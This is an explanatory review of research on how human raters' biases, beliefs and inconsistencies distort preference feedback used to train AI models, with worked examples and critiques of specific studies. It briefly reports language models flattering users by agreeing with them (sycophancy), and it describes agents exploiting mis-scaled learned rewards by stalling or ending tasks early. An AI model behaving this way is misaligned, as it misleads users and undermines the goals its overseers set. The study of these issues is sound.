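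In all three games, workers rated the middling player lower after watching a strong player and higher after watching a beginner. The published test statistics imply that the ratings of a random worker from the control group and one from either of the other groups would differ in the predicted direction 63–69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Each comparison rests on about 70 workers, and one reported p-value, for Beam Rider after a strong player, looks far too small for its test statistic. The control ratings also came from the first video each worker saw, while the other groups rated the middling player second. If workers generally rate second videos more harshly or more leniently, that could distort the percentages, but it could not push the two groups in opposite directions.

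The effect weakened in some conditions. When workers could see the score in Pong, watching a beginner first still raised their ratings of the next player, but the drop after watching a strong player was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). Ramesh and colleagues also found no clear effect when the rated player was 80% of the way through its training, perhaps because workers could hardly tell it from the expert.

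These workers gave scores, but most preference training uses comparisons. If seeing an impressive agent leads a rater to score every later clip half a point lower, the difference between any two of those scores stays the same, and so does her choice between the clips. Contrast effects should therefore distort ratings, such as ChatGPT's thumbs up and thumbs down, more than side-by-side comparisons, though these trials didn't test that.

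### Where the 98% drop comes from

The second half of the study involved no people. Ramesh and colleagues trained agents on the games' own rewards, multiplied by a factor that started at 1 and shrank as the agent's best score rose. The factor stands for a trainer who becomes stricter after seeing good play. It shrank either linearly or exponentially, and it changed either once, halfway through training, or at every new record. (A further version, which changed every two million steps, mostly fell in between.) The average scores at the end of training were:

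| Game | No damping | Linear, once | Exponential, once | Linear, every record | Exponential, every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The paper reports that performance fell by up to 98%, which matches the exponential results in Breakout. But with a single linear change, the agent did better than with no damping in all four games, and its score doubled in Beam Rider. The results only loosely support the paper's conclusion that steeper and more frequent changes do more harm, because in Pong and Space Invaders the linear version did worse than the exponential one when the factor changed at every record.

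In the human trials, workers shifted their ratings moderately after one video, while some simulated trainers withdrew nearly all reward. The 98% figure therefore describes what happens to one kind of agent if its trainer's standards rise that far, and the trials give no reason to think that people's standards do.

### Points scored and decisions made

The usual model of preference feedback assumes that people favour the clip with the larger total reward. Suppose the parcel robot loses a point for every minute and is six minutes from the office it has to reach. In clip A it drives towards the office for two minutes, and in clip B it drives away for two minutes. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly, but almost everyone would readily choose A.

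Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return the agent could still earn from a given state. The robot begins six minutes away, so V(start) = −6. Clip A ends four minutes away and has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. Clip B ends eight minutes away and has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. With differences in regret in place of differences in reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of raters choose A. The formula also removes the unfair advantage of a clip that happens to start near the goal, because it subtracts the value of the starting position.

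Regret has an equivalent definition that also works when luck affects the outcome. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the expected return of the best action in that state, so the best action has an advantage of zero and worse actions have negative advantages. A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed. By this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas a model based on total reward predicts that people will prefer the clip where the ticket wins.

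To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by smaller amounts. The workers played practice rounds to learn these amounts, then each compared 40–50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 50 people and 1,812 preferences remained.

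Knox and colleagues tested each model on choices it had not been fitted to. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, while the total-reward model achieved 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the workers' actual choices, so regret predicts better but leaves much of what people chose unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van improved its position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were responding to more than the dollars earned during the clip.

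The regret model also learned useful rewards from less data. With training sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model did, though both succeeded with larger sets. The setup favored the total-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to improve its performance.

The evidence supports the claim that people take account of where a clip begins and ends as well as what happens in it. One simple game can't establish that they calculate regret, because a worker who just rewards progress towards the destination would make many of the same choices. Exact calculation is also unlikely because the researchers designed the game so that players could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best ones.

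A program makes an error when it interprets the rater's choices with a model she doesn't follow, but her choices are not in themselves errors.

### When a program reads regret as reward

If people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by total reward, the function it fits to their choices approximates the advantage of each action, although engineers will treat it as a reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*).

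With a perfect fit, the mistake does little damage. For the parcel robot, driving towards the office has an advantage of 0, waiting has −1 and driving away has −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can earn at most 0 in total, and only by taking the best action every time, so it learns the correct policy. It may even learn faster, because each score already reflects whether the move was good in the long run.

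In practice, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the scores. If we add 1.5 to every score, driving towards the office scores 1.5, waiting 0.5 and driving away −0.5. A robot that maximises its total then gets half a point for every minute it stands still, and if nothing limits the length of the trip, it gets the highest total by never arriving. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect, so a patrol robot that should keep moving indefinitely would try to end its shift.

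Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had predicted which would do better based on whether the agent could collect a positive total by going round in a loop, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for every further step, though this moved the scores only part of the way to the correct zero point.

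Mistaking an advantage for a reward does the least harm when training treats each answer as a complete episode, as the standard recipe for language models does. Training then favors the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, which is correct whether the score is an advantage or a reward. In a conversation with many turns, however, summing the scores over turns could bring back the false incentive to prolong the conversation or end it.

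Advantages also depend on the dynamics at the time of the feedback. If raters approve of the robot driving to the service corridor because it is the quickest route, the learned function scores that drive highly. If somebody later locks the corridor, a robot with the true reward would recalculate and use the lobby, but a robot that treats the learned advantage as reward still gets credit for driving to the locked door.

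### What raters think the agent can do

The regret model assumes that a rater compares each decision with optimal behavior, but she may instead consider what this particular agent is likely to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly but far worse for one that drifts. A rater who overestimates the car's driving may approve a clip of it taking the cliff road, and the trained car may then copy the clip imperfectly and go over the edge.

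Their model keeps the logistic formula of the regret model but replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under a believed policy:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (believed advantage of A − believed advantage of B))

where each term is the sum over the clip. The believed policy is whatever the rater imagines the agent will do after training. A rater who imagines flawless driving behaves exactly as the regret model predicts.

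In the human study, participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster, for instance by overtaking a slow vehicle, and the other drove more cautiously. Before the comparisons, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

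People who had seen the crashes leaned further towards cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the difference was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes would have the more cautious average about two times in three, which is close to the size of the contrast effect in the Atari ratings. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the study doesn't show whether the crashes, the good driving or both changed people's minds.

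One weakness is that the analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and watching a video of crashes could itself change how confident people feel. If so, the groups may differ partly because of which answers were kept. The videos might also have made people think about accidents in general without changing their opinion of this car. However, participants who had seen the crashes wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, according to safety scores that GPT-4, a language model, gave to the comments.

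Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers tell raters about an agent's known limitations, or show them representative clips of its current behaviour, before asking for preferences. They showed that a short video can shift preferences, but they didn't test whether an accurate video improves them, because they trained no agent on the participants' answers.

### How much can a wrong belief cost?

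Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads a rater to label a fixed set of pairs so that the trained agent earns the highest possible return. Let δ be the rater's error, compared with that ideal, in the value of one action in one state. Assume that her labels contain no noise, that each clip contains a single step and that the agent obeys every label. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ)

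The error matters only if it makes a wrong action look best in that state. This can happen only if the wrong action's value is within δ of the right one's, so the agent loses at most δ per visit to the state. The discounted number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so with δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 20 in total. If it spends only 5% of its discounted time in that state, the bound tightens to 1.

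The proof covers agents that store a separate decision for every state. In a neural network, a wrong label in one state can change behaviour in others, and the paper doesn't resolve that case. Developers can't calculate the bound for a real system because they don't know the ideal belief. The bound is still useful because it shows that the loss grows in proportion to the rater's error, and that errors about situations the agent rarely meets add little loss.

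The paper also reports a simulation of the cliff problem on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent makes some share of its moves at random, whatever it has learned, and a simulated rater assumes some share when comparing paths. The average returns were:

| Rater assumes | Agent moves at random 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
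| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For the agents that made 30% and 50% of their moves at random, the best results came from a rater who assumed the correct rate. That rater beat one who assumed perfect play by about 0.4 at 30% and by 1.1 at 50%. For the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, however, the rater who assumed perfect play did better than the accurate one, by 3.11 to 1.47. The paper's claim that raters often do worse when they assume an optimal agent therefore holds in two of the four columns. A belief closer to the truth didn't always help either, since with the 50% agent, a rater who assumed 10% random moves did worse than one who assumed none.

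### Agreement and assertiveness in language models

The best-known measurements with language models concern agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analysed existing human preference data and, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. This is evidence about people because it comes from real comparisons, whereas later tests by Shapira and colleagues measured the scores of reward models.

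An analysis of existing data is limited to the pairs that raters happened to see. Many users hold true beliefs, and an answer that matches a true belief is usually the better one. Preferring answers that agree with the user becomes a bias when it favors a wrong answer, and testing for that requires questions with known answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark the errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Factual accuracy also had too little influence on overall preference scores. Asking raters about accuracy separately may not be enough to correct preferences, because a confident tone distorted the accuracy judgements too.

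Raters may favour long answers for a similar reason, but the experiment on assertiveness doesn't settle that, since a complex answer can be short. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information or because it looks more thorough. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the number of words while keeping the information the same.

Both studies date from 2023, and people compared answers from models of that time. Raters may still like agreement and confidence as much as they did then, but how often those preferences decide a comparison now depends on the pairs of answers that current models produce. If both answers correct the user, for example, a preference for agreement has no effect.

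### Does strain change what raters prefer?

Crowd workers and contractors do much of the labelling for language models, sometimes for long hours and on distressing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained strain changes what they reward. It predicts that strained raters will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation over answers that move on to advice or outside help. The paper reports no measurements of this effect. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that little is known about the people who rank answers.

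The paper calculates the size of a hypothetical modest effect. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. Training can enlarge an advantage of that size, as it can enlarge a small preference for agreement.

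Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much statistical information as about 48 independent raters. The average shift is still 3 points, but the estimate of it is much less certain.

The most direct test would follow individual raters and check whether their preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. Companies hold the necessary records but rarely publish them. The framework for human feedback by Metz and colleagues lists a rater's exhaustion among the things a description of feedback should include, but a typical preference dataset contains the prompt, the two answers, the choice and perhaps a time stamp. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable within a session and over longer periods, once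 the analysis accounted for topics and changes in instructions.

Outsiders can only examine the finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. A program records features of each answer, such as how early validation appears and the ratio of validating to redirecting sentences. If the hypothesis is right, there should be more validation on distressing prompts and little change on neutral ones, whereas a general tendency towards warmth would increase validation on all prompts.

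The planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of training. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one stage, so the pilot could test whether the measurements work, but not whether tired raters caused any differences between the versions. Even a clear difference between models trained by different workforces could come from the models' data, the workers' instructions or a deliberate decision to make one model warmer.

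### When nobody knows the right answer

Ramesh and colleagues call their control group's ratings the ground truth, but nobody knows what rating a middling Pong player deserves, so the experiment can't show which group came closest to a fair rating. Their main conclusion, that an irrelevant video of another player changed how workers rated the same recording, doesn't depend on knowing the fair rating. Workers were assigned to groups at random, so the groups are unlikely to have differed in some other way, and the difference between their ratings measures the video's effect.

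That reasoning is harder to apply to the driving study, because a video of the car crashing is relevant information. If the car does crash often, the raters who became more cautious improved their judgement, and the ones who saw only good driving were misled. Whether the shift in preferences is a bias or a correction depends on how the car usually drives, which we can't tell from the participants' answers.

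In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues set the standard by telling people what every outcome was worth in dollars, so they could calculate how well a learned policy served the goal. This works only for people who know exactly what they want, but developers use human feedback mostly when nobody can write the goal down. Researchers can also use questions of fact as a standard and count how often raters prefer an agreeable falsehood.

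A reply to a grieving user has no such standard. Suppose an experiment found that exhausted raters prefer pure comfort and rested raters prefer comfort followed by advice. Exhaustion might have impaired the raters' judgment, or the exhausted raters might understand better what a person in distress can take in. The experiment would show that exhaustion affects the labels. To decide which labels to train on, a developer would need other evidence, such as what grieving users say about the replies weeks later, and those users may disagree.

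## Can a bias be told apart from a preference?

A program that learns from people usually sees only their choices. From these it has to infer both what people want and how they choose based on what they want, including the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both, however much of it the program sees.

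### Four explanations for a cup of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour a *planner*. Formally, a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a person if together they produce exactly her behaviour. To make the program's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it has an accurate model of the world and can already predict everything the person will do, so watching her for longer would give it no new information.

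Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. Most people would guess that he wants to be alert at work and asleep at night. Three stranger explanations fit just as well:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible man | Values alertness by day and sleep at night | Chooses drinks that serve these aims |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 point for coffee in the morning or tea in the afternoon, otherwise 0 | Picks the drink with the highest score |
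| Perfect minimiser | −1 point for coffee in the morning or tea in the afternoon, otherwise 0 | Picks the drink with the lowest score |
| No goal | 0 for every drink | Follows a fixed habit |

All four predict the same drink every day of the man's life. Even a passion for hot chocolate fits his behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the goal and outputs his usual drinks. This construction is the whole proof of the paper's first theorem, which states that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour when given that goal.

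An assistant that guesses the wrong goal can do a lot of damage. Suppose that under one goal the worst policy scores 100 points less than the best, and the assistant's policy scores 30 less. If the person wants the exact opposite, the worst policy becomes the best, and the assistant's policy scores 70 less than it. The two losses always add up to 100, so whatever the assistant does, it loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some goal that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

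### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

A programmer can describe the perfect maximiser by starting with a program for the man's habits, then adding a line that awards a point for whatever the habits dictate and another that picks the highest score. Describing the minimiser also takes a couple of minus signs, and describing the man with no goal takes hardly anything beyond the habits. Any explanation that fits already contains a program for the man's habits, because running its planner on its reward function produces them. No fitting explanation can therefore be much shorter than the program for the habits, and these three explanations are barely longer, so they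 are always among the simplest.

The sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the man wants to be drowsy at work and awake at night and chooses whatever serves those aims worst. "Pick the lowest" takes no more code than "pick the highest", so the reversed program is about as long as the original, and we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language that writes the right answer as a single character. The proofs cover only languages in which the steps above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones. Their reason is that a full account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This seems plausible,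 but even if it is wrong, the sensible explanation would only tie with the others. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't put it ahead either.

A program therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

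### Alice calls Bob's bet

The obvious reply is that the theorem allows any planner. People who see a man drink coffee every morning don't wonder whether he is trying to make himself drowsy and failing. Assuming that he chooses what best serves his goals, given what he believes, rules out the minimiser and the man with no goal. It doesn't rule out the man who just likes coffee in the morning, but an experimenter could offer him decaffeinated coffee and see whether he still wants it.

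That experiment works only if he knows what is in the cup. Even with the planner fixed, his choices depend on his beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which goal and belief cannot be told apart. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands.

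Alice may want money. She works out the odds from the cards, expects to win, and calls. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case, she judges from his confidence that he has the tens, expects to lose, and calls. Alice is perfectly rational in both cases, but her two possible goals for this hand are opposites.

Her behaviour in other circumstances could show whether she has a bias or a preference. If she can see Bob's cards, for example, she no longer has to guess who will win, so her choice reveals what she wants. Similarly, a false belief that rain damages the robot and a real liking for shelter would explain a rater's choice of the covered route on rainy days equally well. Asking about a sunny day would distinguish the two, because only a rater who likes shelter for its own sake would still choose the covered route.

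These tests assume that the person wants the same things and reasons in the same way in both situations. The data can't confirm this, but most people would accept it for two poker hands played on the same evening.

### Learning the planner from data

A program that assumes the wrong model of how a person plans can infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that assumes she overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft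 so that she can write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They simulated people walking through random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which gave or took away points. One kind of simulated person planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby rewards, took detours to avoid such temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

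The learned planner was a neural network that took a maze and a reward function and returned a policy. The researchers trained it to reproduce the simulated people's behaviour. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched what a person had done in a maze with unknown rewards.

To get around the impossibility result, they first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. That assumption isn't enough, because someone who pursues the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it could also behave consistently across every maze. One version of the method therefore received the true rewards for 7,000 mazes, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. Another version was given no rewards and relied on the assumption that people are close to optimal. It first trained the network on simulated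 perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased people's behavior.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred goals. Averaged over the twelve kinds of people, the version with known rewards scored 90% and the version that assumed near-optimal people about 86%. The same network scored 67% when trained to assume perfect planners and 80% when trained to assume noisy ones, so learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one.

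When the researchers left out the initial training on perfect planners, the score of the version with no known rewards fell to about 3%. Yet in new mazes it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, against 64% for the version with the initial training. It had found a planner and a set of rewards that together fitted the behaviour, as the theorem implies can happen, but the rewards were useless. A program can therefore predict what people do accurately and still be wrong about their goals.

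The network also only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm that made no allowance for bias. Given the behaviour of a perfect planner, the exact algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned planners. It also outperformed them on every biased person who made no random errors, even though it wrongly treated those people as unbiased. The network's approximation errors hurt its performance more than its flexibility helped, and Shah and colleagues concluded that agents will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

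Their full results complicate that conclusion. For a person who planned well but chose with some randomness, the exact algorithm scored only 9%, while both learned planners scored about 90%. Over all twelve kinds of people, the exact algorithm averaged 72%, well below the learned planners. Real people's choices are noisy, so the comparison may favor learning more than Shah and colleagues suggest. But real people may also plan differently from one task to the next, which would violate the assumption that every version of the method relies on.

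### When a known bias helps

If a program knew how a person's reasoning goes wrong, the flaw could make her goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality*, the simulation study that found heavy losses from using the wrong model, gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether she cares a lot about speed or a little, so her driving doesn't reveal how much she cares. A driver who looks only a moment ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she swerves off the road to pass the car in front.

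The simulation gave the driver one of four sets of priorities, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. A program then estimated her priorities from how she merged, given how many steps ahead she planned. It typically assigned her true priorities the same 25% probability when she planned seven steps ahead, 44% when she planned five, and 50% when she planned three.

Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A person who always picks the better option doesn't show how much better it is. If people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, their error rate indicates the size of the difference. This is how preference training infers a reward difference of 1 from a 73% majority.

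These gains depend on having the right model of the bias. When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But in many cases, a program that knew the kind of bias and was wrong about its strength still did better than one that made the usual assumption of noisy rationality. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. All the people in the study were simulated, and the program knew their biases because the researchers had built them in.

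### What a test can add to watching

A system that doesn't know the bias could try to discover it by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, such as restaurants, that each succeed or fail with an unknown probability. The user forms an opinion of each restaurant from her visits. She mostly goes where she expects the best meal, but tries others when she is unsure. An AI system sees where she eats, but not how good the food is or what she thinks of it.

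Suppose she misjudges 25% of good meals as bad and 15% of bad meals as good, whatever she expected. A restaurant that is good 60% of the time then seems good to her

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.51

or 51% of the time. An unbiased user in another town, whose restaurant really is good 51% of the time, has exactly the same experiences on average and makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can beat a coin toss at telling these two users apart, however long it watches. In their simulations, trained classifiers were right 50% of the time.

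The proof holds even for a bias that reverses the user's ranking. If she recognises only 30% of good meals and mistakes 80% of bad ones for good, a restaurant that is good 90% of the time seems good 35% of the time, and one that is good 10% of the time seems good 75% of the time. She will end up eating regularly at the worst restaurant, and her choices will look like those of a sensible person who has found the best one.

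Armstrong and Mindermann's program is given the facts about the world and has to infer the goal. Here the goal is clear enough (good meals), but the system lacks the facts. It could detect the bias if it learned how good the meals really were, and in the simulations a system that saw the outcomes gradually did so.

With confirmation bias, the distortion instead grows with the user's confidence. The surer she is that a restaurant is good, the more likely she is to see a bad meal there as a good one. In 4,000 simulated runs, 46% of such users got stuck on an option they had favoured from the start, which succeeded only 50% of the time, when another option succeeded 80% of the time.

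To expose this bias, the system makes the favoured option fail several times in a row. Suppose the user's opinion of a restaurant amounts to five good meals and one bad one, so she expects a good meal 83% of the time. After 16 more bad meals, an unbiased user has 5 good meals out of 22, or 23%, and goes elsewhere. A user with a very strong confirmation bias remembers all 16 as good, which gives her 21 out of 22, or 95%, and she comes back. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types reliably if the system could also force the user to keep choosing the option. If it let her choose freely, it needed 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had only about 10 failures on average because she soon stopped choosing the option.

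The biased users in that test had an extreme bias. The settings that Biechy and colleagues chose made these users mistake more than 99.9% of failures for successes, and weaker biases are harder to detect. The proof also assumes that biased and unbiased users start with the same opinions. An unbiased regular who has had 500 good meals out of 600 would still put the chance of a good meal at 81% after 16 more bad dinners, so she would go back and the test would wrongly classify her as biased.

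Biechy and colleagues also prove their two main results for different biases, showing that watching can't reveal a fixed bias and that interference can reveal confirmation bias. They leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. Forced failures don't help with a fixed bias if the user sometimes misses a good meal but never mistakes a bad one for good, since she then judges every ruined dinner as an unbiased user would. If she sometimes mistakes bad meals for good, nobody yet knows which intervention would identify the bias.

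Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend tests with consent, low stakes and evidence that the user can check. Asking a rater about a sunny day is also an intervention, but it changes only the question and doesn't make anyone's outcome worse.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

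All these methods assume that the person has a goal and that the hard part is finding it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people always have one. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

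Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Their strictest test used cases in which one person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

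The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, because the content contained nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person's rating of a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

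These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their contradictions. The researchers also based their explanations on their own reading of the content. Someone who scored a greeting at 10 may have just read a much better reply, much as the Atari workers became harsher after watching an expert. That would be a contrast effect in a person who does have a preference.

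The second test used PluriHarms prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The ratings came from only three pairs of prompts, so other prompts might give quite different percentages.

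Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, which flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They write in their abstract that this filtering shifts the average rating by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. In their analysis, however, 13.19 points is the gap between two groups, with the more consistent half of the raters judging prompts more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the entire less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

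Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistency isn't ordinary noise, because inconsistent raters also tend to rate more leniently. But the scale could produce this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can rarely contradict herself by 15 points, so severe raters will look consistent even if they think little about each prompt. Filtering for consistency would then favour severe raters. The flipped verdicts show that the labels depend heavily on whose ratings count, but not which labels are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

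People can also misunderstand a question consistently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every test of consistency without answering the question the developer meant to ask.

An inconsistent rater may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, this can reasonably be treated as a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry model would give A a score about 1.1 higher than B's. However, a rater with no opinion who always picks the first answer would also choose A 75% of the time if A came first in three out of four comparisons. Showing raters each pair in both orders would reveal the difference. Most preference datasets don't repeat questions in this way, and the researchers chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because the same people had rated similar items in them.

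### The faultless chooser inside the person

Behavioural welfare economists face a similar problem because they want to judge policies by people's preferences even though people make mistakes. Many try to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a faultless chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological grounds for believing that such a chooser exists, and argue that correcting someone's reasoning need not leave her with consistent preferences.

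A cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know all about both and make no error of logic, and how much she wants each one may simply depend on which she sees first. An economist who says that the display biased her choice has to assume that she has a preference which doesn't depend on the display, and that assumption is what is in dispute. A program that splits a person into a reward function and a flawed planner is built on the same assumption. Using it to correct an exhausted rater's labels on replies to grieving users means assuming that she has a rested opinion of those replies, which she may never have formed.

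The best reply from behavioural welfare economics does not assume an inner chooser. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose to rank cake above fruit only if, in every situation that counts, the person never takes fruit when cake is available. The cafeteria customer takes fruit on some days and cake on others, so neither ranks above the other. An economist may exclude a situation if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors in Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. Anyone can recognise this mistake without a theory of what the pedestrian really wants, because the evidence is about the traffic.

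The covered-route rater's choices in the rain are mistakes of this sort, so an engineer can set them aside and keep the ones she makes in sunshine, without having to imagine a perfect version of her.

The approach still needs someone to decide which situations count, and that decision is a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann say no data can replace. A false belief about rain is an easy case, but exhaustion is much harder, because a tired rater who prefers comfort to advice may understand both replies and want something different from what she wanted that morning. If both sets of choices count, the ranking doesn't put either reply above the other, and the developer still has to train the model to write one of them.

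## How can an agent infer a person's mistaken beliefs together with the goal?

An engineer who knows that a rater is wrong about rain can ignore the rater's rainy-day choices. When nobody knows which of a person's beliefs are false, an agent can look for a reward function and a set of believed dynamics that together explain the person's feedback. It then plans with the inferred reward and the true dynamics, using the mistaken beliefs only to interpret the person's choices.

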